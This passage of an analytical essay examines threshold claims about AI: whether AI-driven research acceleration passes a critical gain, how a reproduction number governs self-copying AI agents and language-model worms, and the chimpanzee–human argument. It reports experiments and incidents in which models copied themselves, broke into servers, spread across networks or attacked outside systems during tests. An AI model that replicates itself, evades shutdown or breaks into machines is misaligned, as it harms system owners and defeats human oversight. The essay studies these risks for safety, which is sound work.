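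This result is fragile. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* in November 2026 that Anthropic staff were informally reporting about a twelvefold uplift from internal models. Neither Cotra nor Cunningham and colleagues put that figure into the formula. The table does so, and also varies some of the other assumptions.

| Uplift since February 2025 | ECI points gained | Share of research effort that the uplift multiplies | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain around the loop |
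|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16 | All | 3-fold | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 16 | All | 3-fold | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | 16 | All | 3-fold | 1.01 |
| 12-fold | 20 | All | 3-fold | 0.81 |
| 12-fold | 16 | Half | 3-fold | 0.50 |
| 4-fold | 16 | All | 10-fold | 1.18 |

If the uplift is twelvefold and nothing else changes, the loop's gain is almost exactly one, the critical value. But the staff were using models newer than Opus 4.8, so the uplift must be spread over more than 16 points, and one extra point is enough to bring the gain back below one. Research also needs compute for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't multiply. If labour accounts for half of research effort, a twelvefold uplift in labour increases effort only 3.5-fold, and the gain falls to 0.50.

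Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would put the gain above one even with a fourfold uplift. But research inputs have probably grown faster since coding agents arrived, which would lower the return to research again.

The uplift figures are also uncertain. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff from earlier in the year and gave it little weight, partly because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. METR argues in a note, based on the same eightfold figure, that an uplift above twofold is plausible.

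All of these sums average over the whole period since February 2025, but whether progress accelerates from here depends on the effect of the next ECI point. If uplift did rise from fourfold to twelvefold, and all of it counted as research effort, the recent gain was above one if the rise took fewer than about seven ECI points and below one if it took more. I would not rely heavily on either answer, and a regulator should not either.

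### Speed and gain are different things

The elasticity condition leaves open how soon anyone would notice that the gain had passed one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, addresses this with a model that adds a delay. It has a reproduction number too, though what reproduces is an increment of research ability and not a machine:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

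Here *a* is how much one more unit of capability could raise the productivity of AI research, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how much harder the extra unit makes further progress. Suppose an extra unit could make research 10% more productive but makes further progress 8% harder. If 70% of the benefit survives, *R* is about 0.88. If the company streamlines its testing so that 90% survives, *R* rises to about 1.13, and the loop becomes supercritical without any increase in the model's capability.

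This formula doesn't include the total amount of research. More money, staff or chips make everything happen faster, including the exhaustion of easy ideas, so they leave *R* unchanged in Burtsev's basic model. Progress can therefore be fast when *R* is below one or slow when it is above one.

Acceleration can have other causes. Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress once without any feedback loop. A total's growth rate can also rise while the growth rate of each part stays constant. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of their combined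 revenue rose, the total grew faster.

The delay matters because an improvement can't help with research until it reaches a working successor model. If this cycle takes a time *τ*, the effect of a small improvement can multiply by at most *R* per cycle, however much research goes on. With a half-year cycle, doubling takes at least 3.6 years if *R* = 1.1, but could take as little as six months if *R* = 2.

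Amplification can also end by itself. In Burtsev's model, *σ* grows without limit as a research paradigm approaches its ceiling, so *R* eventually falls below one, though a breakthrough can raise the ceiling and start another episode of amplification. Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts". If the code that runs a model on its chips is 50% efficient, AI can at most double that efficiency. And if training requires two processes and AI speeds up only one, the other soon takes up nearly all of the training time.

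### What happens at the critical value

Burtsev ran the model with different values of *a*. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the ceiling and artificial superintelligence (ASI) 80% of the way there. He used expert surveys to choose a baseline in which AGI takes 24 years without feedback. Both placements are arbitrary and the baseline looks slow as of late 2026, so only the comparison between rows means much. The peak values of *R* follow from his formula.

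| Scenario | *a* | Peak *R* | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid AGI-to-ASI | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Even feedback far below the critical value shortens the time between AGI and ASI by 19 years. Above the critical value, that time ranges from twelve years to less than six months, so "supercritical" covers both a transition that institutions might keep up with and one that they almost certainly couldn't.

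The table has no row just below the critical value, but we can calculate one from Burtsev's equations. If we ignore the half-year delay for simplicity, *a* = 2.8 gives a peak *R* of 0.99 and AGI after about 12.78 years, while *a* = 2.9 gives a peak of 1.02 and AGI after about 12.52 years. Crossing the critical value brings AGI forward by about three months, roughly the same as a similar change in *a* on either side of it.

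The threshold claim about AI research thus has a mechanism behind it, but there probably wouldn't be a visible jump when the gain rises above 1, just as there isn't in a reactor.

The industry as a whole may cross the threshold even if no single company does, because laboratories learn from each other's papers, products and former employees. If a unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further units there and 0.4 at the other, neither laboratory is supercritical alone. But if both improve by one unit, each gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round, so the pair is supercritical. In Burtsev's simulations, an open network of individually subcritical laboratories went from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for more secretive competitors, even though the open network put in 20% less effort. The numbers are invented for illustration, but the mechanism is sound,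 so measuring one company might not reveal a gain above one in the industry.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best measurement so far does come from one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work there by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

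METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

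When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Earlier scores may have understated what Anthropic's models could do, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that released models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

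METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The 80% estimate is much harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

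A doubling matters for Anthropic's safety policy. METR thinks the company may already have crossed the policy's early-warning threshold by July, as it explains in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But a doubling doesn't show that the gain is above one. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if outside inputs grow steadily and the gain around the loop is a constant *m* below one, capability progress settles at 1/(1 − *m*) times its speed without the loop. The same sum applies to neutrons in a subcritical reactor.

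A gain of 0.5 is therefore enough to double the pace of progress permanently. METR's low figure of 1.3 corresponds to a gain of 0.23, and its high figure of 3 to a gain of 0.67, so the whole range is compatible with a subcritical loop. It is also compatible with a supercritical loop, because a loop takes time to build up, and a twofold speed-up after one year could be an early stage of a much larger speed-up.

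To tell these apart, METR would need to know whether progress is still speeding up when staff and compute are held fixed, or how much extra research each new model makes possible. Comparing average speeds in two periods can't answer either question. The measure also covers tasks with clear answers, and Cunningham and colleagues consider a near-term acceleration more likely on such easily checked tasks than across all tasks.

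### Will the acceleration compound?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the doubling implies a much larger speedup in researchers' labour. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of two- to threefold to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. Algorithms in turn depend on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold.

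Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, researchers must be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, although the true figure could be much higher or lower. This estimate is consistent with the twelvefold uplift that staff report.

Cotra next argues that better AI should speed researchers up further, which should bring still better AI. If this acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the argument that raised the uplift estimate from four- to ninefold up to tenfold also shows why compounding isn't automatic, since some of each new uplift is needed just to maintain the current rate of progress. The elasticity condition tests whether any is left over. On Cotra's assumption that labour is half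 of research effort, a twelvefold uplift over 16 ECI points gives a gain of only 0.50. That figure is an average, so it doesn't refute her, but a tenfold uplift doesn't by itself establish a runaway loop.

The technologist Ramez Naam has long argued that a loop of AIs designing smarter AIs would fizzle out, because designing a mind probably gets harder faster than the mind gets smarter. If the difficulty grows with the square of the mind's intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as that team, which is less intelligent than the AI itself.

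The example assumes that an AI twice as intelligent as its makers does twice as much research. If it did four times as much useful research, perhaps because it also ran faster or in more copies, it could design its equal, and the loop would be at the critical value. If it did more than that, the loop would be supercritical. The example also assumes that each AI designs a mind from scratch, but in practice researchers build on the best existing algorithms. Diminishing returns are real, and Naam is right that Good ignored them, but they stop the loop only if they outweigh what better AI adds to research.

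### Compute as a bottleneck

AI systems that do research still need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If labour and compute are close substitutes, brilliant researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing their experiments well. If they are strong complements, like drivers and lorries, extra researchers soon run short of compute, and the gain from adding more falls as AI labour becomes abundant.

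Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who are also among Cunningham's co-authors, used leading laboratories' spending in 2025 to study whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They appeared to be substitutes under one model, but complements under another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute, which would be informative but expensive.

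Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson find the loop more plausible. They argued in 2025 that automated researchers could produce an explosion in software even with a fixed stock of chips. Historical data, including their own estimates, suggest that algorithmic progress doesn't keep accelerating without an additional loop, but AI labour would be such a loop. Better algorithms also reduce the compute a given kind of experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

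That helps less if the experiments have to be big. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. If so, new algorithms would be of limited use until someone built the data centres to exploit them. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale *because* compute was growing quickly, and might look for different ones if it stopped growing. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

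Compute can also grow. Davidson and three co-authors published a general theory in 2026 that includes loops through the economy, in which better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips are used to make better AI. In the version Cunningham and colleagues use, the loops' contributions add up, and acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds one. If the software loop contributed 0.56, the economic loops would need to contribute more than 0.44.

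It is unclear whether the economy can supply that. Todd estimates that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and eightfold, annualised, in 2026. But investors still finance most of the companies' spending, and in a recent survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their own firm's productivity or employment over three years. Local opposition also stopped at least twenty American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

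The economic loops are also slower, since power stations and chip factories take years to build, while a software improvement can reach the next model in months. If the software loop alone stays below one and only the total exceeds one, AI progress would accelerate at about the pace of construction, as delayed neutrons set the pace in Fermi's reactor. If the software loop exceeds one by itself, construction would no longer limit the acceleration.

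## AI agents that copy themselves

AI could also become more dangerous by multiplying, even if no single system became more capable. Arguments about this often conflate the claim that an AI model can make a working copy of itself with the claim that copies at large would each make, on average, more than one further copy before someone shut them down.

Measles shows the difference between being able to multiply and continuing to spread. The virus can multiply in any child who isn't immune, but in a town where nearly everyone is immune, each case leads on average to less than one new case, and outbreaks die out. For AI agents too, the ability to copy has no critical value, but the average number of further copies each copy makes has a critical value of one.

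### The reproduction number

In epidemiology, the *reproduction number*, *R*, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. It is the feedback gain of things that copy themselves, so its critical value is one, as it is for neutrons in a reactor. *Cellular Superspreaders*, a paper on HIV, approximates *R* as the number of susceptible people an infected person meets, multiplied by the chance of infecting each one. For an AI model, the equivalent is the number of times a copy tries to copy itself in its lifetime, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds.

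A high success rate doesn't imply a high reproduction number (*R*). If a model succeeds 81% of the time but each copy gets only one attempt, *R* is 0.81 and the copies eventually die out. If it succeeds 6% of the time and each copy gets twenty attempts, *R* is 1.2.

Even when *R* is above one, the first copy may fail to reproduce, or its few successors may. Let *s* be the probability that a line started by one copy never dies out. If the number of new copies per copy follows a Poisson distribution, the number of those new copies that start lasting lines is also Poisson, with an average of *Rs*. The chance that there are none is *e*^(−*Rs*), so

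$$s = 1 - e^{-Rs}$$

When *R* is one or less, the only solution is zero. The second column of this table gives the solutions for higher values of *R*, and the other two columns give the results if copies differ more from one another.

| *R* | Poisson | Shutdown equally likely at any moment | A few copies do most of the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% | 23% |
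| 2 | 80% | 50% | 36% |

*Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea* describes all three kinds of distribution. The third column may suit AI better than the second, because some copies would run for months and others would be caught within an hour. The last column uses a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion parameter of 0.5, a standard way to model diseases in which most patients infect nobody.

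In every column, the chance that one escaped copy starts a line that lasts is zero when *R* is one and rises smoothly as *R* increases. This is less reassuring if many copies escape, because with Poisson copying and *R* at 1.1, ten independent copies have an 86% chance of starting at least one such line. As with a subcritical reactor, a line that is certain to die out can still grow first. At *R* = 0.9 the average line has ten members, although about 41% of lines never get beyond the first copy.

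### The "red line" claim of 2024

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two freely downloadable models could already copy themselves. The paper's term "red line" comes from international statements on AI safety, which list self-replication among the few things AI systems should never be able to do.

The researchers gave each model software for running commands, started it in the folder that held its own files, and told it to replicate itself on the local device. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate working copy in 5 of 10 trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B did so in 9 of 10. Neither model refused. In one failed trial, the system tried to fix a fault by killing the process that ran its own model, which ended the attempt. They also got copies to make further copies by telling the first system to pass the instruction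 on.

The forum review *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* answered "Yes and no" to whether this was concerning, and complained of statistical gaps. With ten trials, 5 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%, but one success is enough to prove that a model can copy itself. The larger problem is that Pan and colleagues also warned of an uncontrolled population of AIs, while their trials provide no estimate of *R*, because the copies ran on computers that the researchers supplied, with no rent to pay and no defenders to avoid.

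The group repeated its claim in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). According to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), 11 of the 32 models the group tested in one study copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed".

Whether a model has crossed the line also depends on what counts as self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the copy to run on another machine or cluster. The main trials of Pan and colleagues would not meet that requirement, but an earlier run between two networked computers would. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, grades the ability by level because copying to another machine is much harder than copying a file on the same one. Eight leading models completed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations.

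The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, divides the ability differently, with separate tasks for obtaining resources, obtaining a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), running them on new hardware, and staying there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of passing within ten tries on 15 of the 20 task groups. That is a lenient standard, since a 7% chance per try is enough to meet it if the tries are independent. RepliBench also never required a model to complete all the steps in a row.

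### From copying files to breaking into computers

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together. An agent had to break into a server with a deliberately planted weakness, install a model there and get it running. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16% of such runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%.

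Outsiders can't access Claude's weights, so the Claude models installed a copy of Alibaba's Qwen instead of copying themselves. Qwen models trying to copy themselves succeeded between 0% and 33% of the time. After a single prompt, one of them spread to three more computers in 2 hours and 41 minutes, ending up on three continents. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

Refusals also lower *R*, because a copy that refuses the instruction it inherits makes no further copies. When Air and colleagues tested the third step of a chain, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs and produced a working copy in 6, or about 1%. But anyone who downloads a model can train it not to refuse, so refusals offer little protection against someone who spreads copies on purpose.

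A *worm* is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to plan its attacks. They released it in a sealed network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. Over fifteen seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines and reached as many as seven generations.

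A useful estimate of *R* has to come from the early stages of an outbreak, before the worm runs out of machines to infect. Averaging over all the infected machines gives a figure slightly below one however fast the worm spread, because every infected machine except the first was infected by exactly one other. An outbreak that ends with 21 infected machines, for example, contains 20 infections, so the average is 20/21, or 0.95.

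*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) makes an early estimate of spread, but for malicious text that passes between simulated agents without changing their weights. Even among agents infected early enough to have plenty of time to spread the text, 43% infected no others, while the top fifth caused 62% of infections. Screening what the most widely read agents share could therefore prevent a disproportionate number of infections.

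*AgentWorm* (2026) also studies self-spreading text and reports reproduction numbers from 2.0 to 4.2. Each is a measured success rate multiplied by an assumed five contacts per round of interaction, so it counts new infections per round, not over the whole time an agent stays infected. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents per round, an agent stays infected for 20 rounds on average. Even at the lowest reproduction number, it would infect about 40 others in that time while most other agents are still uninfected. If operators clean up half of infected agents per round, it would infect about four at the same reproduction number.

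The latest warning comes from Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman (2026), whose *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* concerns cheap devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A small model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Small models could do many of the individual steps of replication, but made mistakes when combining them. A larger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with it by the end of 2026.

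They also expected such a replicator to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. But a population has a doubling time only if it is growing, so that forecast assumes *R* is above one. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's advice to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for replicators that "are here to stay".

### What a copy would need in the wild

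In 2024, METR named this danger *rogue replication* and described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the result as a self-sustaining population that outlives the task it was deployed for. A population sustains itself only if each copy makes at least one more on average. Most of the figures below come from Air and colleagues.

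| Factor | Evidence so far | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Copying rate | 30 to 60 minutes per copy; up to 33% success for models copying themselves | How often a copy would find a suitable machine |
| Cost of computing | $1 to $2 an hour to rent one suitable chip | How much computing copies could steal |
| Income | Test tasks only | Whether a copy could earn more than its rent |
| Detection | A median of 10 days for intrusions into companies | Whether AI copies would be easier to notice |
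| Lifetime | No direct measurement | How long an average copy would run |

Multiplying the existing figures gives an implausibly high *R*. If a copy makes one attempt an hour for ten days and a third of its attempts succeed, *R* is 240 × 1/3, or 80. This assumes that every hour the copy finds a new server like those in the experiment, with the right chips, a simple weakness and no defences. If only one attempt in 80 were aimed at such a server and the rest failed, *R* would be one. Nobody has measured that fraction, but Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers is probably the main bottleneck.

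One objection to the threat model is that computing costs money. A copy that rents a chip at $1.50 an hour has to earn $36 a day to keep running, and more to reproduce. Suppose a new copy needs a week's rent, $252, to get started. A parent that earns $40 a day saves $4 a day and needs 63 days to pay for one copy. A parent that earns $72 a day needs seven days. For a copy that lasts a month, *R* would be about 0.5 in the first case and above 4 in the second, so modest differences in income could decide whether the population grows.

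Guan and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that their worm runs on stolen computing power, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. But the machine's owner still pays for that power and may notice. The worm can also run out of suitable machines. Cheap household devices are much more plentiful than servers with powerful chips, which is why Zhou and Freeman's scenario is worrying even though their replicator would be slow.

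Another objection is that defenders adapt. They could stop older worms by fixing the few flaws those worms exploited. That would work less well against Guan and colleagues' worm, because it plans a separate attack for each target. It even read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. On the other hand, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that copying a weights file is replication without evolution, because the copy is perfect. Each copy can look for a way round a new defence, but unlike a virus, the weights won't get better at this through natural selection.

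Air and colleagues warn that stopping such a population would mean disabling every copy. Ending it at once would require that, but defenders could also end it gradually by pushing *R* below one and keeping it there. With 10,000 copies and *R* at 0.8, the expected number remaining would take about 42 generations to fall below one, and the population would make around 40,000 more copies in the meantime. If each generation lasted ten days, this would take over a year.

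### Agents that work together

The calculations so far assume that *R* doesn't depend on how many copies there are. It might, if copies help each other. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population that loses a fraction *μ* of its agents in each round. A successful attempt adds *κ* new agents for every existing one. If attempts succeed with probability *p*, an agent lasts 1/*μ* rounds on average and adds *κp* agents per round, so

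$$R = \frac{\kappa p}{\mu}$$

The population grows if *p* is greater than *μ*/*κ*. When agents work separately, *p* depends only on how capable each one is. When they pool their discoveries, *p* rises with the size of the group, *N*. Crawley and Tanaka assume that every doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by the same proportion:

$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

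Here *p*₀ is the success rate of a tested group of size *N*₀, and *β* measures how much cooperation helps. In the paper's main example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the population needs 20% to grow, and *β* is 0.035. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would find *R* = 0.5 and might conclude that the model was safe. But *p* reaches 20% at about 463 agents, and a larger group would grow even though no agent had become more capable.

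Ecologists call this a *strong Allee effect*. The critical population size follows from how the agents interact, so this threshold claim has a mechanism, but the size itself is very uncertain. If *β* were twice as large, the critical size would be 86 agents, and if it were half as large, about 13,400.

There might also be no threshold near that range. In the model, agents in large groups are no more likely to be caught than agents in small ones. If instead the fraction lost per round doubled between 16 and 463 agents, *R* would still be 0.5 at 463. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy, and suggest that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions while measuring how the agents' success rate changes. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for teams of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at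 16 agents.

### Which line have models crossed?

In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka wrote that nobody had yet observed a population takeoff. The nearest events were break-ins during tests. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, agents at OpenAI used an internal message board to share weaknesses they had found and coordinate attacks on outside systems. Crawley and Tanaka cite this as a case of agents recruiting an AI system that was already running, which in their model adds to the population without copying any weights.

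Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models got into real systems after a misunderstanding left a test environment connected to the internet, although the prompt had described the environment as simulated. These incidents are evidence that models can break into computers that nobody prepared for them, which makes laboratory success rates harder to dismiss. We can't tell from them how long a copy would survive afterwards.

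The lack of reported spread is only weak evidence that *R* is below one. Someone has to release a copy before it can spread, and a small population could go unnoticed for a while. A population that started with one copy and doubled every five days would have only about a thousand copies after 50 days.

The "red line" that Pan and colleagues described is therefore an ability that models have. That ability ranges from duplicating a folder to breaking into a well-defended server, so where to draw a single line is a choice. The claim that copies would multiply without limit has a mechanism and a critical value, *R* = 1, but nobody knows whether *R* is above or below 1 for today's models. *R* could also cross that value without any change in the models, because it depends on how many vulnerable machines there are and how quickly their owners notice an intruder.

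## The comparison between chimpanzees and humans

Each threshold discussed so far comes from a loop in which neutrons, price changes, research or copies produce more of themselves. The best-known argument for a threshold in intelligence itself starts by comparing chimpanzees with humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present it on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

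Chimpanzee and human brains have the same main parts, such as a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Human brains have somewhat different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but no "engineering" module that would explain why humans have gone to the moon and chimpanzees haven't. The main difference is that human brains are three or four times larger, and our ancestors' brains reached that size in small steps. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence has at least one threshold, and that AI could probably cross one too.

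The anatomical premise is well supported. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted cells in dissolved brain tissue and found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as a typical primate brain would have if enlarged to human size.

The step from anatomy to a threshold is much weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the difference might have come from communication, a grasp of abstract concepts, something nobody has thought of, or a combination that worked only once every part was good enough. They don't give a loop or a critical value for any of these, and they say they have no idea where the thresholds are or how close AI is to them. Of the five questions to ask of a threshold claim, they can answer only the first (brain size varies) and part of the fourth (humans build rockets).

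The size of AI models doesn't help locate the threshold either. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights and that GPT-4, four years later, had about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That 1,200-fold increase equals between five and six and a half successive enlargements of the size that separates a chimpanzee's brain from ours. The models improved a great deal, but no single enlargement produced a gap like the one between the two species. If a threshold exists, tripling the size of a system produces such a gap only when the system is already close to the threshold.

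Comparing only chimpanzees and humans is also a problem because the species that came between our common ancestor and us are extinct. The gap may therefore be what Economos called a merely apparent difference in kind. The extinct species left tools. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) lists stone flakes from as early as 3.4 million years ago, hand axes by 1.8 million years ago, wooden spears and hearths by about 300,000 years ago, and barbed bone points and shell ornaments between 90,000 and 65,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* already existed around 160,000 years ago and made the same type of stone tools as Neanderthals. Most of the progress from those tools to moon rockets happened without further brain growth.

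### What evolution was selecting for

The most influential reply came from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) for a *slow takeoff*, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even that would be faster than any growth in history. His main reason was that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it usually comes first, and a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would already transform the world. In a summary, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he called the chimpanzee comparison the best argument on the other side, because a slightly worse human seems to be a chimpanzee, which has little economic value.

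Christiano conceded that if evolution had selected mainly for skill with technology, the comparison would suggest that tripling an AI's computing power could radically expand its abilities. But chimpanzees did not evolve to do science or accumulate culture. Selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if their group would gain a lot. Evolution also does not favour an ability because it will be useful a thousand generations later. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore have gone unused for a long time. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful all along, so Christiano expected usefulness to grow more steadily.

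In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage. His central answer was that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for. He argued that natural selection got from something like a chimpanzee to a human by adding relatively few genes, so there must be small changes to a mind that make it far more general, and AI developers could find such a change too. He also rejected the idea that a system with 95% of the technology should have at least a tenth of the impact. Chimpanzees do not get a tenth of the way to the moon, and no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier.

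I think Yudkowsky is right that the human case shows such changes are possible. It doesn't show that AI developers will find one suddenly, and he allowed that a different kind of AI might follow a smoother path. He said that training by *gradient descent*, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, already leaned somewhat in that direction.

Events since 2021 favour Christiano on one point, because current models lack some abilities that every healthy adult has, such as learning continuously on the job, yet are much more useful than chimpanzees. They write software and have probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. One reason, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo mentions in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), is that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, whereas an animal in the wild has to do everything for itself. Yudkowsky's prediction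 that the world economy would stay on its old trend until very late is harder to dismiss, because many executives still see no effect from AI on their firms.

Ngo's essay is also the most careful assessment of Christiano's reply. Ngo splits the reply into two claims. He gave a 50% chance to the first, that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He gave a 30% chance to the second, that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make their systems much more capable. Christiano's reply requires both claims to be true. If they were independent, which Ngo doesn't assume, the chance of that would be 15%.

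The low figure for the second claim comes partly from the history of AI. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. Ngo also doubts that anyone would have predicted the enormous benefits of culture before seeing an example. If a neglected idea works better with more computing power, discovering it later produces a bigger jump. AI progress could plausibly be sudden for this reason, but the cause would be a late discovery and not a critical level of intelligence.

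### A threshold in culture

A rival explanation of humans' lead over chimpanzees does involve a critical value. Perhaps our ancestors became slightly better at passing on what they knew, which was enough for knowledge to begin to accumulate. The engineers who sent people to the moon relied on knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone.

Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, worked out when a learned skill can survive in a population at all. Suppose each young animal tries to learn the skill from *n* randomly chosen adults, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p* if the adult has the skill. If a share *x* of one generation has it, the share in the next generation is

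$$x_{t+1} = 1 - (1 - p\,x_t)^n$$

When the skill is rare, the right-hand side is approximately *pnx*, so each skilled animal leads to about *pn* skilled animals in the next generation. The product *pn* is therefore a feedback gain, and the skill persists only if it is above one. With a single teacher the skill always dies out eventually, because no animal copies perfectly. With two teachers, *p* has to exceed 0.5. Solving the equation for two teachers gives the share of the population that has the skill in the long run:

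| Chance of learning from one skilled teacher | Long-run share with the skill |
|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | 0% |
| 0.51 | 8% |
| 0.55 | 33% |
| 0.60 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 89% |
| 0.90 | 99% |

The share rises smoothly but quite steeply from zero. Improving learning from 0.45 to 0.50 has no lasting effect, while improving it from 0.50 to 0.55 gives a third of the population a permanent skill.

Chimpanzees have crossed this threshold for some skills. Lewis and Laland cite 39 chimpanzee traditions, including ways of using tools, that are customary in some groups and absent in others. But chimpanzees mostly lack *cumulative* culture, in which each generation improves on what it inherited.

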